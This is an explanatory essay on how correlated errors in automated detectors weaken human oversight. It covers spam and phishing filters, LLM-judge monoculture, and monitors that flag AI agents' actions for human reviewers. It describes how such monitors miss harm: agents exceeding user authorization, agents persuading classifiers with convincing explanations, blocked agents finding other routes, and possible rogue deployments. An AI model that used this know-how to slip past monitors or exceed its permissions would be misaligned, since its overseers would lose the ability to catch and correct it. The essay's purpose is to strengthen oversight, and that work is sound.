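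In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Together they were worth 2.18 independent judges, and at that level of correlation, adding more models could not raise the total above about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

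Other studies agree that models' errors overlap, but not on how much. The ten judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) were worth 3.51 independent judges, because the correlation between their errors was only about 0.2. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) found that 32 judges were worth about two votes when measured by whether each judge was right or wrong, and between four and seven when measured by how varied their errors were. The first measure is the relevant one for a detector, since a user needs to know whether the verdict is right.

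A majority vote is therefore a weak safeguard. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5%. At least one model had the correct answer on 98.4% of the questions, but it was often outvoted. A security system could instead flag a message whenever any detector does, which would catch more scams but also raise more false alarms.

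### Shared blind spots or hard questions?

Two models may fail together just because some questions are hard. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalyze the data that Kim and colleagues used and show that whether such shared failures count as monoculture depends on how much agreement one expects from independent models. Nikhil Garg worked on both studies.

The new analysis estimated how hard each question was from how many models got it wrong, then looked for agreement beyond what difficulty would predict. In the smaller set of models, most of the correlation disappeared, and some correlations became slightly negative.

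However, this method can also hide real monoculture. If every model has the same blind spot, the questions they all miss will look hard. The researchers trained 40 very similar models to predict people's incomes, and when they analyzed only those 40, the models did not appear correlated. The correlation showed up after they added other kinds of models, which got some of the "hard" cases right. They conclude that the smaller set of language models may have no monoculture, or may be so uniform that the method can't detect it. In the larger, more varied set, they did find some monoculture, with models clustering by developer.

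Kohli also adjusted for difficulty, but difficulty explained only 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved, or 14% with a finer adjustment. The results probably differ because Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed about an item. If most models fail on an item that people find easy, Jo and colleagues count it as a hard question, while Kohli counts it as a shared blind spot. Kohli's baseline is more useful for judging whether people can catch what the models miss.

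The reason both detectors missed a scam matters for choosing a remedy, though it makes no difference to the recipient. A more varied set of detectors can fix a blind spot that comes from shared training data, but it can't fix a miss that happens because the scam contains nothing suspicious.

### How often would a filter have to fail?

In the earlier example, 10,000 of every million messages were deceptive. Of these, 2,000 succeeded without a filter and 60 succeeded with the 99% filter. If that filter stops working and people still miss 60% of the deceptive messages they see, 6,000 succeed, three times as many as in a population that never had a filter.

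The filter still comes out ahead on average unless it fails very often. If it is down for a share d of the time, average losses exceed those of the unfiltered population when

6,000 × d + 60 × (1 − d) > 2,000

or when d is above 1,940 / 5,940, about 33%. Even if people had come to believe every message they saw, so that all 10,000 succeeded during a failure, the filter would have to be down about 20% of the time. A filter that fails for one hour a week is down 0.6% of the time, which gives an average of about 95 successful deceptions per million messages.

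This calculation makes the filter look better by assuming that attackers don't send more messages while it is down and that every successful deception does the same amount of harm.

### Why it matters that losses arrive together

Suppose 1,000 companies each have a detector that fails one day in 100. If the failures are independent, about ten companies are affected on a given day, and rarely more than 20. If all the companies use the same detector, no company is affected for 99 days, and then all 1,000 are affected on the same day. The average number of failures per day is the same, but a repair service that can handle 20 companies a day would need 50 days to help them all.

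The same goes for fraud teams and bank help lines, which plan for ordinary days. People also lose their alternatives. A traveler whose airline has grounded its flights can't switch to another airline that is also down. If total harm grew with the square of the number of simultaneous victims, the filter in the example would start doing more harm than good when it was down about 11% of the time, instead of 33%.

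Attackers can also exploit shared mistakes. An attacker might target 20 equally large email providers whose filters each miss 5% of phishing emails. The attacker opens an account with one provider and tries different versions of an email until one gets through, which takes about 20 attempts. If all the providers use the same filter, that version reaches everyone. If their filters are independent, it reaches the first provider's users and about 5% of the rest, roughly 10% of everyone. With a correlation of 0.6 between the filters' misses, it reaches about 64%. The average miss rate is 5% in all three cases, so it doesn't reflect this difference.

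When detectors vary, a provider that catches a scam can also alert the providers that missed it. If every detector misses the scam, the first warning has to come from a person.

### Are people's mistakes any more independent?

People share mistakes too, so comparing one detector with millions of independent minds is unfair. If people's errors have a correlation of 0.2, the middle of the range Spiro cites for human forecasters, the effective-number formula implies that a million people provide only as much information as five independent ones.

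Kohli estimates that ten people were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges, and nine models to about 2.2 to 2.5. But the study defined the correct answer as whatever most of 100 people had chosen, so a mistake that most people make would count as correct. This probably makes people look more independent than they are.

In lie detection, people's shared tendency to believe others can do more damage than a shared detector. Unaided judges in the weekend-plans experiment missed 84% of lies. Two such judges would catch at most 32% between them, so at least 68% of lies would fool both, however different their reasoning. The classifier missed 19%, so even if everyone relied on it, fewer lies would fool everybody. But it would also wrongly accuse 47% of honest writers, and if everyone used it, they would all accuse the same people.

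### Fixing a mistake for everyone at once

Hedden and Raghavan argue that critics exaggerate the dangers of monoculture. They mostly discuss hiring, and note that the number of people left without a job depends on the number of jobs, not on how many algorithms employers use. That point doesn't apply to fraud, because the number of successful scams isn't fixed.

Their other arguments apply better here. They argue that a single algorithm can combine several different ones and perform at least as well as those would separately, although they doubt that this is always practical. The results on majority voting suggest that combining today's language models would bring only modest gains. They also argue that a fault may be easier to find and remove when all outcomes depend on one algorithm.

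Google's 2009 mistake supports this, since correcting one file removed the warnings for everyone within an hour. Nobody could correct millions of people's misconceptions that quickly. CrowdStrike also replaced its faulty file quickly, after 78 minutes according to the times in its *Windows crashes related to Falcon Sensor* (2024). But computers that had already crashed couldn't simply download the corrected file. According to GeekWire, the fix involved starting each machine in safe mode and deleting the faulty file. It took until July 29, ten days after the crash, for about 99% of the affected software's usual installations to be back online.

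Releasing updates in stages limits the damage a bad one can do. CrowdStrike now tries new detection rules on a small group of computers first and extends them to larger groups if nothing goes wrong. This works well against crashes and floods of false alarms, which show up immediately in the first group. But a rule that causes the detector to miss a new scam could pass every stage, because the computers would keep running and no alarms would go off. The company would find out only if someone recognized the scam without the detector's help and reported it.

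## What does this mean when humans oversee AI through AI alerts?

AI agents are models that carry out tasks by running commands, editing files and using other software. They take far more actions than people can review, so developers use a second AI system, called a monitor, to check the record and alert a person to anything suspicious. Much like someone with an email filter, that person can judge only what reaches her.

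### From an agent's action to a human reviewer

When an AI agent acts, the software around it saves a transcript. The monitor scores how suspicious the transcript looks and, if the score passes a threshold, alerts a human reviewer, who decides whether the activity is a real problem and what to do about it. Normally nobody reads the transcripts that don't trigger an alert. The GovAI analysis *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* calls monitoring "offline" when it happens after the agent has acted, which means the reviewer can limit the damage but can't prevent the action.

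Some systems intervene sooner. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for models trying to break out of a test environment. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human.

Several automated stages may also come before a person is involved. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four that precede human response: probes of the model's internal activity, a model that reviews what the agent did, an agent that investigates, and a further automated investigation. OpenAI also tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and audits current internal traffic.

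Each stage can lose a harmful action. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the monitor reads 95% of transcripts and flags 90% of the harmful ones it reads. Later filters keep 90% of those, and reviewers recognize 80% of what they receive. The whole system then catches

0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.80 ≈ 62%

of harmful actions, although no single stage looks bad. GovAI concluded that outsiders couldn't judge the overall effectiveness of any real developer's monitoring from published information. Anthropic reported how often its monitors flagged synthetic attacks, which are transcripts written to contain harmful behavior, but not how many of those reached a human. OpenAI reported that its monitor had flagged every transcript that employees flagged independently, which means little if employees notice only obvious cases.

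### A million actions a day

Suppose a company's agents take 1,000,000 actions a day, of which 10 are harmful, and the monitor has a hit rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 0.1%.

real alerts: 10 × 0.9 = 9

false alarms: 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

Reviewers receive about 1,009 alerts, and 9 of them are real. Nobody ever sees the tenth harmful action.

At five minutes per alert, reviewing the queue takes 84 hours a day, the work of ten or eleven full-time reviewers. Reading all million actions at that pace would take more than 10,000 reviewers. The company's small team could instead read 1,009 actions chosen at random, but they would come across a harmful one about once every 99 days. Humans can't oversee this many actions without AI, which is the strongest argument for AI alerts.

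A lower threshold would catch more of the harmful actions. If the monitor's scores follow the normal curves behind d′, its d′ is about 4.4, and the options look like this:

| Harmful actions flagged, of 10 | False alarms a day | Alerts for each real one | Review time a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 210 | 27 | 18 hours |
| 9 | 1,000 | 112 | 84 hours |
| 9.5 | 3,200 | 340 | 270 hours |
| 9.9 | 20,400 | 2,060 | 1,700 hours |

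Raising the number of harmful actions flagged from 9 to 9.9 multiplies the reviewers' work by 20. It helps only if the reviewers remain almost as good at recognizing real alerts. If they recognize 80% of the real alerts in the shorter queue, they must recognize at least 73% in the longer one, or the company will catch fewer harmful actions than before.

The AI developer Anthropic has published real figures for a similar choice. Its coding agent, Claude Code, has an "auto mode" in which a classifier, rather than the user, approves or blocks the agent's actions. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a fast first stage errs toward blocking, and a slower second stage rechecks whatever the first one flagged. Adding the second stage cut the false alarm rate from 8.5% to 0.4% on 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions, but it raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on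 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user authorized.

At a million actions a day, the first stage alone would catch about one more harmful action than the full system, but it would also raise 81,000 more false alarms. The miss rates are rough because they come from only 52 cases. But even the full system's false alarm rate is four times the one in the invented example, and would produce about 4,000 false alarms a day.

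Anthropic can accept that rate because most of these flags never reach a person. The classifier blocks the action, and the agent usually finds another way to do the task. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

### When people approve each action themselves

Without auto mode, Claude Code asks the user's permission before it runs most commands. Users accepted 93% of these requests according to Anthropic's earlier account, and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Careful users would also approve nearly every request if nearly all were safe, so these rates don't prove carelessness. Users do reject some requests, including 39% of the plans Claude Code proposed, though people can dislike a plan for reasons unrelated to safety.

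The ways users avoided the requests are more worrying. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written rules that let commands run without asking them first, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission requests altogether.

Anthropic also ran an experiment on whether people notice a dangerous request. An outside research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while the classifier blocked 89% of them. Testers rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, but the classifier's rate did not change.

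The gap is so large that the main finding is probably right, even though Anthropic sells the product that did better. But the testers weren't working on their own code and had little to lose, so real developers may be more careful. Some of the decline could also come from testers who clicked quickly, since they got through more requests. Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers rejected harmless commands, so we can't tell whether they weren't skeptical enough or were bad at spotting harmful commands.

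Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, and an AI model graded the harm, so the difference may not come from the classifier.

In August 2026, Anthropic started making auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Anthropic had earlier acknowledged that switching to auto mode could be a step backward for anyone who had been reading every request carefully.

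### Tired reviewers and rare targets

People who review alerts for a living should do better than those testers, because they know they are looking for harm and that a monitor found something suspicious in each transcript. Permission requests don't indicate that anything is suspicious, because Claude Code issues them for whole categories of action, most of them harmless.

Fatigue still seems likely to affect people who review AI alerts, because doctors overrode at least half of drug alerts in most studies despite their training and the high stakes. Reviewers also have a heavier workload than participants in the experiments on warnings. At five minutes each, a reviewer handles 96 alerts a day, while the students in the app-store experiment saw about five a day and still became much less likely to reject risky apps. On an average day, fewer than one of those 96 alerts is real, so a reviewer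 can correctly mark every alert in a shift as harmless.

The prevalence effect may be weaker for reviewers than for people without a monitor, because the monitor raises the share of harmful items they see from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 112. But that share is still close to the 1% condition in Wolfe's search experiment, where people missed 30% of targets. If reviewers missed 30% of the real alerts, the company would catch 6.3 of its 10 harmful actions a day instead of the 9 that the monitor flags.

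I expect a smaller drop than that. A reviewer has minutes rather than seconds to investigate, and can look up what a command did. The laboratory effect was also stronger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right, and a reviewer who wrongly closes an alert may never find out. But if she never finds out, she also can't learn from the mistake.

### What an empty queue means

Relying on the absence of an alert matters more here than it does for email. In the example, an unflagged action has about a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of being harmful, so it is reasonable to trust most unflagged actions. But someone with a spam filter can still catch a scam that gets through. The reviewer never sees the actions the monitor passed, so she can't catch the tenth harmful action, however skilled or suspicious she is.

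Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that staying in control requires a working loop of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do, and intervening. When humans oversee AI through AI alerts, the monitor does the sensing, and better decisions by the reviewer can't make up for what the monitor misses.

A drop in alerts can also mean either that the agents behaved better or that the monitor missed more. If the monitor in the example read only half of the actions, reviewers would get about 505 alerts a day instead of 1,009, and the monitor would miss 5.5 harmful actions instead of one. Reviewers can tell from the alerts what share are real, but not what share of harmful actions the monitor catches. To find that out, they need to plant attacks or read some of the unflagged transcripts.

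Gaps in coverage occur. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that filters meant to stop models from helping people build biological weapons did not run on one category of traffic from May 2025 to April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access through the affected platforms. These filters were designed to catch misuse, not to monitor agents, but here too the absence of a flag was no evidence that a conversation was harmless.

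Outside reviews in 2026 also found gaps in how developers monitor their own agents. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), by METR, which evaluates AI models, assessed agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but lacked the means to make these deployments highly robust.

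Besides alerts, Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists other ways to learn of a problem: informal monitoring during ordinary internal use, checks on proposed code changes, and reports from outside users. These depend partly on people noticing something odd without a prompt from a monitor, and people may notice less often if they assume a monitor is running.

### When an AI explains the alert

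A reviewer will soon learn that more than 99% of alerts are false, so she is unlikely to defer to every one. The greater risk is that she defers to a later AI stage that has investigated an alert and recommends closing it. She is then an AI-assisted rater, a person who judges one AI's work with another AI's help.

The experiments on lie detection and spam suggest that reviewers could trust an AI monitor too little or too much. People often overruled lie detectors that were more accurate than they were, and a reviewer might do the same with a good monitor. But a fluent chatbot persuaded most people even after repeated mistakes, and people who judged emails with a chatbot were less likely to mention the sender's address. An AI-written summary could similarly lead a reviewer to skip the part of the transcript that shows the harm.

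These experiments are an imperfect guide to paid reviewers. A stranger's account of weekend plans contains little to check, whereas a transcript records the commands an agent ran. A reviewer who opens the transcript should therefore find it easier to reject a bad summary. GovAI recommends that developers report the share of synthetic attacks that reviewers escalate after receiving them. That figure would show how well reviewers perform with AI assistance, but to learn whether the summary helps, a developer would also have to test reviewers without it.

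Anthropic gives its classifier the user's messages and the agent's commands but withholds the agent's explanations, because an agent might give a convincing reason for a dangerous action. When Anthropic added the agent's messages and the output of its commands, the classifier got worse at catching agents that overstepped. Human reviewers might also judge better if they saw the commands before the explanation.

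### When the monitor makes the agent's mistake

Monitors and agents are often similar models, sometimes from the same company, and Goel and colleagues found that AI judges favor models that resemble them. This similarity can make a monitor least reliable on the harmful actions it is meant to catch. Suppose an agent deletes files without permission only when it misreads an instruction as granting permission. A similar monitor is likely to misread the same instruction and miss the harmful deletion.

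The misses Anthropic found partly fit this pattern. In most of the ones it examined, the classifier had recognized the dangerous action but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. A user might have asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change without agreeing to overwrite its history. The classifier missed 17% of real cases of overstepping but only 5.7% of synthetic attempts to leak data. A shared misreading could explain that gap, or consent may simply be harder to judge than a data leak.

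Correlated misses also weaken the protection of watching an agent over many steps. Suppose a harmful plan takes three actions and the monitor has a 10% chance of missing each one. If the misses are independent, all three actions get through 0.1% of the time. If the misses always happen together because one misunderstanding causes them all, that rises to 10%.

People can catch what a monitor misses only if they make different mistakes. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers allows a rough check. The classifier let through 116 dangerous commands, and testers rejected six of them, or 5%. They rejected 137 of the 937 it blocked, or 15%. If the mistakes had been independent, testers would have caught about 16 of the 116. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%. Trained reviewers would probably catch more, but the commands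 that got past the classifier seem to have been harder for people too.

One advantage of an AI monitor is that its developer can correct its mistakes for every user at once. Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had worked against auto mode, then tested the improved classifier on others that Anthropic had never seen. Anthropic says the improved classifier caught about half of the attacks the original had missed and missed about 2% of those the original had caught. Across all of Apollo's attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

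### The automation-bias clause in EU law

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to supply "high-risk" AI systems in a way that enables the people overseeing them to remain aware of automation bias. The Act describes this bias as a tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on a system's output. Overseers must also be able to disregard or override the output and to stop the system.

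The clause does not apply yet. The high-risk rules were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that a recently adopted amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed them. According to AKOS's *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a regulator's summary, the rules will apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws. The Annex III list includes hiring, credit scoring, and lie-detection tools for police and border authorities.

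Awareness alone may not change much. In Chen and colleagues' phishing experiment, feedback on their answers made people more accurate, but being told how reliable their aid was did not. The clause also concerns reliance on a system's output and does not specifically address overseers who trust a system because it raised no alert.

The clause is also unlikely to cover much of the monitoring described here. Whether a system counts as high-risk depends mainly on its purpose, and writing software is not on the list. From December 2027, the clause will protect a border officer who uses an AI lie detector, but generally not an employee who reviews alerts about a developer's coding agents.

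## What keeps human judgment working alongside a detector?

People who work alongside a detector see few real deceptions and seldom learn which ones it missed. Varying a warning's appearance slows habituation, and "verified" labels keep people from reading a missing warning as approval, but neither gives people practice or shows them what the detector missed. Other remedies try to provide that practice or feedback. A rival approach is to prevent harm even when someone is deceived.

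### Planted threats in baggage screening

Airports have long tested baggage screeners by planting fake threats in their routine work. Threat image projection inserts a stored image of a bomb, gun or knife into the X-ray of a passenger's bag. When the screener reports a threat, she learns immediately whether it was planted.

The CTX 5000 scanner automatically flagged possible explosives, and a person decided which alarms were real, much as reviewers of AI alerts do now. In *Test and Evaluation Plan for Threat Image Projection with the CTX 5000*, written for the US aviation agency, Cormier and Fobes (1996) expected the benefits of practice spread through the working day to last longer than those of a single block of training.

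Planted images do measure screeners' skill at finding real prohibited items. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analyzed nearly 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the screeners' scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners found 79% of the items. A screener whose score on planted images was one standard deviation above average had nearly 1.5 times the odds of finding a real item, which would raise 79% to about 85%. Even a rough comparison required scores based on roughly 100 planted images per screener.

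It is less clear that planting makes screeners better. Scores rose over the four years, but screeners may have learned to recognize the images, since the airport replaced as few as 10% of them a year. Every screener saw planted images, so there was no comparison group. Planted threats were also easier to find than real ones. According to Buser and colleagues, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) found that screeners considered about a third of the images unrealistic.

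Experiments with planted targets have had mixed results. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports a benefit from adding them to a laboratory search. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over double screening, in which two people read each image. Planted cases might still help someone who works alone.

The AI company in the earlier example could try this with less than two hours of extra review a day. Its reviewers get about 1,009 alerts a day, of which 9 are real. Adding 20 planted attacks a day would raise the share of harmful items to 2.8%, close to the 2.9% of bags with planted threats at the European airport. Each reviewer would see about two planted attacks a day, so collecting 100 results per reviewer would take around 11 weeks.

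### Simulated phishing

An employee who clicks on a simulated phishing email usually lands on a page that explains the mistake, which security companies call embedded training.

*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) tested training on 14,733 randomly chosen employees of a large company over 15 months. Each employee received eight fake phishing emails, and half of the employees saw a training page if they fell for one. The group with training clicked 3,593 times and the group without it 3,087 times. The trained group also took more dangerous actions, such as entering a password (2,730 versus 2,155).

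One possible reason is that the training may have encouraged people to rely on the company's defenses. Among questionnaire respondents who remembered the training page, 43% said it had made them feel safe, and 40% chose the statement that the company was protecting them from bad emails. This is only a hint, because just 151 people completed the questionnaire.

Two large field experiments also found little benefit from anti-phishing training. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, followed hospital employees in San Diego through eight months of fake phishing emails. Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, gave employees of a US financial technology company lectures, lectures with exercises, or no training, and later sent each employee one fake phishing email.

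| Field experiment | Employees | Change in click rate with training |
|---|---|---|
| Lain and colleagues | 14,733 | up about 0.9 points |
| Ho and colleagues | 19,789 | down 1.7 points |
| Rozema and Davis | 12,511 | up 0.7 points (not significant) |

Rozema and Davis had only 462 people in their untrained group. Their result is consistent with both a benefit of about two points and a harm of more than three, so it doesn't contradict the small benefit at the hospital.

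The choice of email affected click rates far more than training did. At the hospital, 1.8% of recipients clicked the link in a fake password notice, while 30.8% clicked the link in a fake notice about vacation policy. An employer can therefore report almost any click rate by choosing easier or harder emails. Over the eight months, 56% of employees clicked at least once.

This also makes success stories hard to interpret. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025), a year-long study of more than 1,300 employees at 20 companies, reports that people who failed a test and completed training were 70% less likely to repeat the mistake. At the hospital, the average click rate was also 70% lower for a fake OneDrive notice (9.2%) than for the vacation email. Someone who received the vacation email first could appear to have improved that much without learning anything. Only a comparison with similar people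 who failed and got no training can show whether the improvement came from the training or from an easier test.

Training does so little partly because few people read it. At the hospital, more than half of training sessions ended within 10 seconds, and people completed only 24% of them. Those who completed an interactive session were 19% less likely to click later than those who started one without finishing. People who completed the ordinary reading page showed no such benefit, and Ho and colleagues take this as a sign that the interactive version taught something. But finishing the interactive version required answering every question, so the people who finished may simply have been more conscientious.

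In *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024) sent three simulated phishing emails over six weeks to 4,554 employees to find out which part of training works. A simple message warning of consequences worked as well as training material, so the benefit seems to come from the reminder that phishing exists. In the terms used earlier, these employees lacked vigilance more than skill. Neither rewards for reporting nor compulsory training for the people who clicked most improved behavior.

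Some people are also much more likely to click than others. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) studied 19,341 university employees over 17 campaigns. Those who clicked on one fake email had a 20% chance of clicking on the next, compared with 9% for those who hadn't. Most of that gap came from lasting differences between people, but clicking and seeing the training page also seemed to raise the chance of clicking next time by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. Everyone who clicked was sent to a training page, so the study can't separate the effect of the page from that of the click. Pages that urged people to report phishing largely removed the increase, but that comparison is based on only 17 emails.

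Warnings worked much better than training in the 15-month experiment. Employees clicked 3,964 times when the fake emails had no warning, 1,427 times when they had a short one, and 1,289 times when the warning also listed reasons for suspicion. The extra detail made no significant difference. These figures probably overstate how well warnings work, because the company attached them only to fake phishing emails. Employees saw no false alarms that could teach them to ignore warnings, and some may have worked out that a warning meant a test.

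### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Another remedy is to have the reviewer record her own answer before she sees the AI's, then let her revise it. She can't copy the AI in her first answer, so she has some reason to look at the evidence herself. Her first answers also provide an ongoing test of how well she judges without the AI, so her employer could notice if her discernment declined.

However, committing to an answer first doesn't make people hard to persuade. In the four-week MIT study and the experiment by Jones and colleagues, the AI changed many participants' minds after they had answered. These results don't compare answering first with seeing the AI's answer first, so people might have been even easier to persuade in the second case.

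Asking people to judge before they see the detector's result can also lead to worse decisions. People in the lie-detection experiments already overruled classifiers that were better than they were, and committing to an answer first would give them another reason to do so. Judging first makes more sense when the person has evidence to check, such as a transcript of an AI agent's commands.

If answering before seeing the AI's answer added one minute to each of the 1,009 daily alerts, the company would need about two more reviewers. People may also resist the extra step, as many Claude Code users did with permission requests, and a bored reviewer could enter any answer just to see the AI's. Asking for first answers on a random 5% of alerts would take less than an hour a day. It would show how well reviewers judge without help, though it wouldn't make them more careful with the other 95%.

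### Auditing what the detector passed

None of this reveals what the detector missed. For that, someone has to read items it did not flag.

Suppose a share p of unflagged items is deceptive. The chance that n randomly chosen items include none of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true share is below p, an auditor needs that chance to be 5% or less:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives n ≈ 3/p

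This is called the rule of three. The table adds the reading time at five minutes per item, the pace assumed earlier for AI transcripts.

| Claim to establish with 95% confidence | Random items needed, with no deception found | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 in 1,000 is deceptive | 3,000 | 250 hours |
| Fewer than 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 2,500 hours |
| Fewer than 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 250,000 hours |

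If one deceptive item turns up among the 30,000, the auditor can claim only that fewer than about 1 in 6,300 is deceptive.

An audit is practical for email. HealthTech's *Out Phishing* (2025) reports that UC San Diego Health, where Ho and colleagues ran their experiment, receives about 30 million emails a month and blocks half. With a 99.9% success rate, roughly 15,000 malicious emails could still get through, or about 1 in 1,000 of those delivered. A random sample of 3,000 delivered emails would have a 95% chance of including at least one malicious email. Reading them at 10 seconds each would take about eight hours, but auditors would have to read other people's mail.

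Reading a random sample of actions is far too weak a check for rare harm by AI agents. In the earlier example, the monitor misses one harmful action among a million. An audit of 30,000 actions would almost certainly find nothing, and that result could not rule out nearly 100 missed harmful actions a day.

The sample auditors read has to be random because the most important deceptions the detector misses may not look suspicious. If auditors read only what users complain about, they won't find deceptions that users didn't notice, and if they read only items that scored just below the threshold for a flag, they won't find those the detector confidently scored as safe. They can read more of the borderline items, as long as every item has a known, nonzero chance of selection.

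Auditors also miss deceptive items, particularly when they read thousands of honest ones in a row. Mixing in planted deceptive items shows how often this happens. If auditors catch 70% of the planted items, they need to read about 43,000 items instead of 30,000 to support the same claim.

Planted cases can also test the detector directly, and much more cheaply, because the testers already know the right answers. If a monitor catches all of 300 planted attacks, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1% of attacks like those. A company can then estimate how many real ones it misses:

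missed = real attacks flagged × (1 − hit rate) / hit rate

If a monitor flags 9 real attacks a day and catches 90% of planted ones, the estimate is one missed attack a day, which no random audit of practical size would have found. But if the planted attacks were too easy and the true hit rate is 60%, the monitor misses six a day. Testers can plant only the kinds of attack they think of, so a small random audit is still worth doing to look for others.

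The same planted attacks can help a company choose a second detector. The best choice is the one that catches the most attacks the first misses, even if another detector is more accurate overall.

### Reports from people

People who notice something wrong need a way to report it even when the detector hasn't flagged it. Lain and colleagues tested this by adding a button to a company's mail program that let employees report suspicious emails. About 10% of the reports of fake emails arrived within five minutes and 30% to 40% within half an hour. Employees kept reporting at a steady rate for 15 months.

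Over the last five months, employees' reports helped uncover 252 real phishing campaigns, with a total of 28,830 emails that had all got past the company's filter. The reports were right 68% of the time, or 79% if spam counts as suspicious. An automated system sorted them, leaving about one and a half emails a day for the IT department.

Most employees don't need to be good at this. Participants reported about 9% of the fake emails they received. If each recipient independently has a 9% chance of reporting, the chance that at least one of 50 recipients does so is

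1 − 0.91⁵⁰ ≈ 99%

For an email sent to one person, it is 9%. Reporting therefore works well against mass phishing but poorly against an attack aimed at a single accountant.

Companies also have to act on reports quickly. Rozema and Davis found that someone reported the email before anyone clicked on it in 9 of the 17 campaigns that drew both reports and clicks. In those nine, the first report typically came about 30 minutes before the first click, so the company would have needed to remove the other copies within that time to prevent any clicks.

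If an automated system sorts the reports and has the same blind spot as the filter, it will dismiss the reports that reveal what the filter missed. The company's system ran slower checks with stricter settings, which helps. A person could check whether it helps enough by reading a random sample of the dismissed reports.

### Removing the need to detect deception

Some security researchers would put the effort into technical protection rather than human judgment, since people are poor at spotting deception and training barely helps. Ho and colleagues conclude that an organization with a limited budget would probably gain more that way, though they didn't test this.

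Their main example is the login. A hardware security key ties proof of the user's identity to the real site's web address, so a fake site at another address receives nothing it can use, even if it completely fools the user. Passkeys do the same with a phone or computer. A password manager offers weaker protection because it fills in a password only on the correct site, but the user can still copy the password across by hand.

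This protects against password theft better than anything that relies on vigilance, as long as the site doesn't also accept a weaker login. If an attacker can get in by asking the user for a reset code, the user must again judge whether a request is honest. Ho and colleagues also note that these tools have usability problems and stop only certain kinds of phishing. Three of the eight fake emails in the 15-month experiment carried attachments instead of links, which a security key doesn't stop. A company can reduce that risk by blocking macros, the small programs that such attachments often contain.

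Payments are harder to protect. The woman who paid the fake customs fee sent the money herself, so the scammer didn't need her password. A bank can delay unusual transfers, and when an email gives new account details, a company can require staff to confirm them by calling a number they already have. Staff then don't have to judge whether the email looks genuine, but they do have to follow the rule even when the sender claims the matter is urgent.

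A false news story does harm when people believe it, so nothing can substitute for detecting it. With AI agents, restricting access can partly replace detection. If a company denies an agent access to customer data or live systems, nobody has to detect the agent misusing them. But an agent whose job is to edit files needs permission to edit them, and that permission also lets it make harmful changes.
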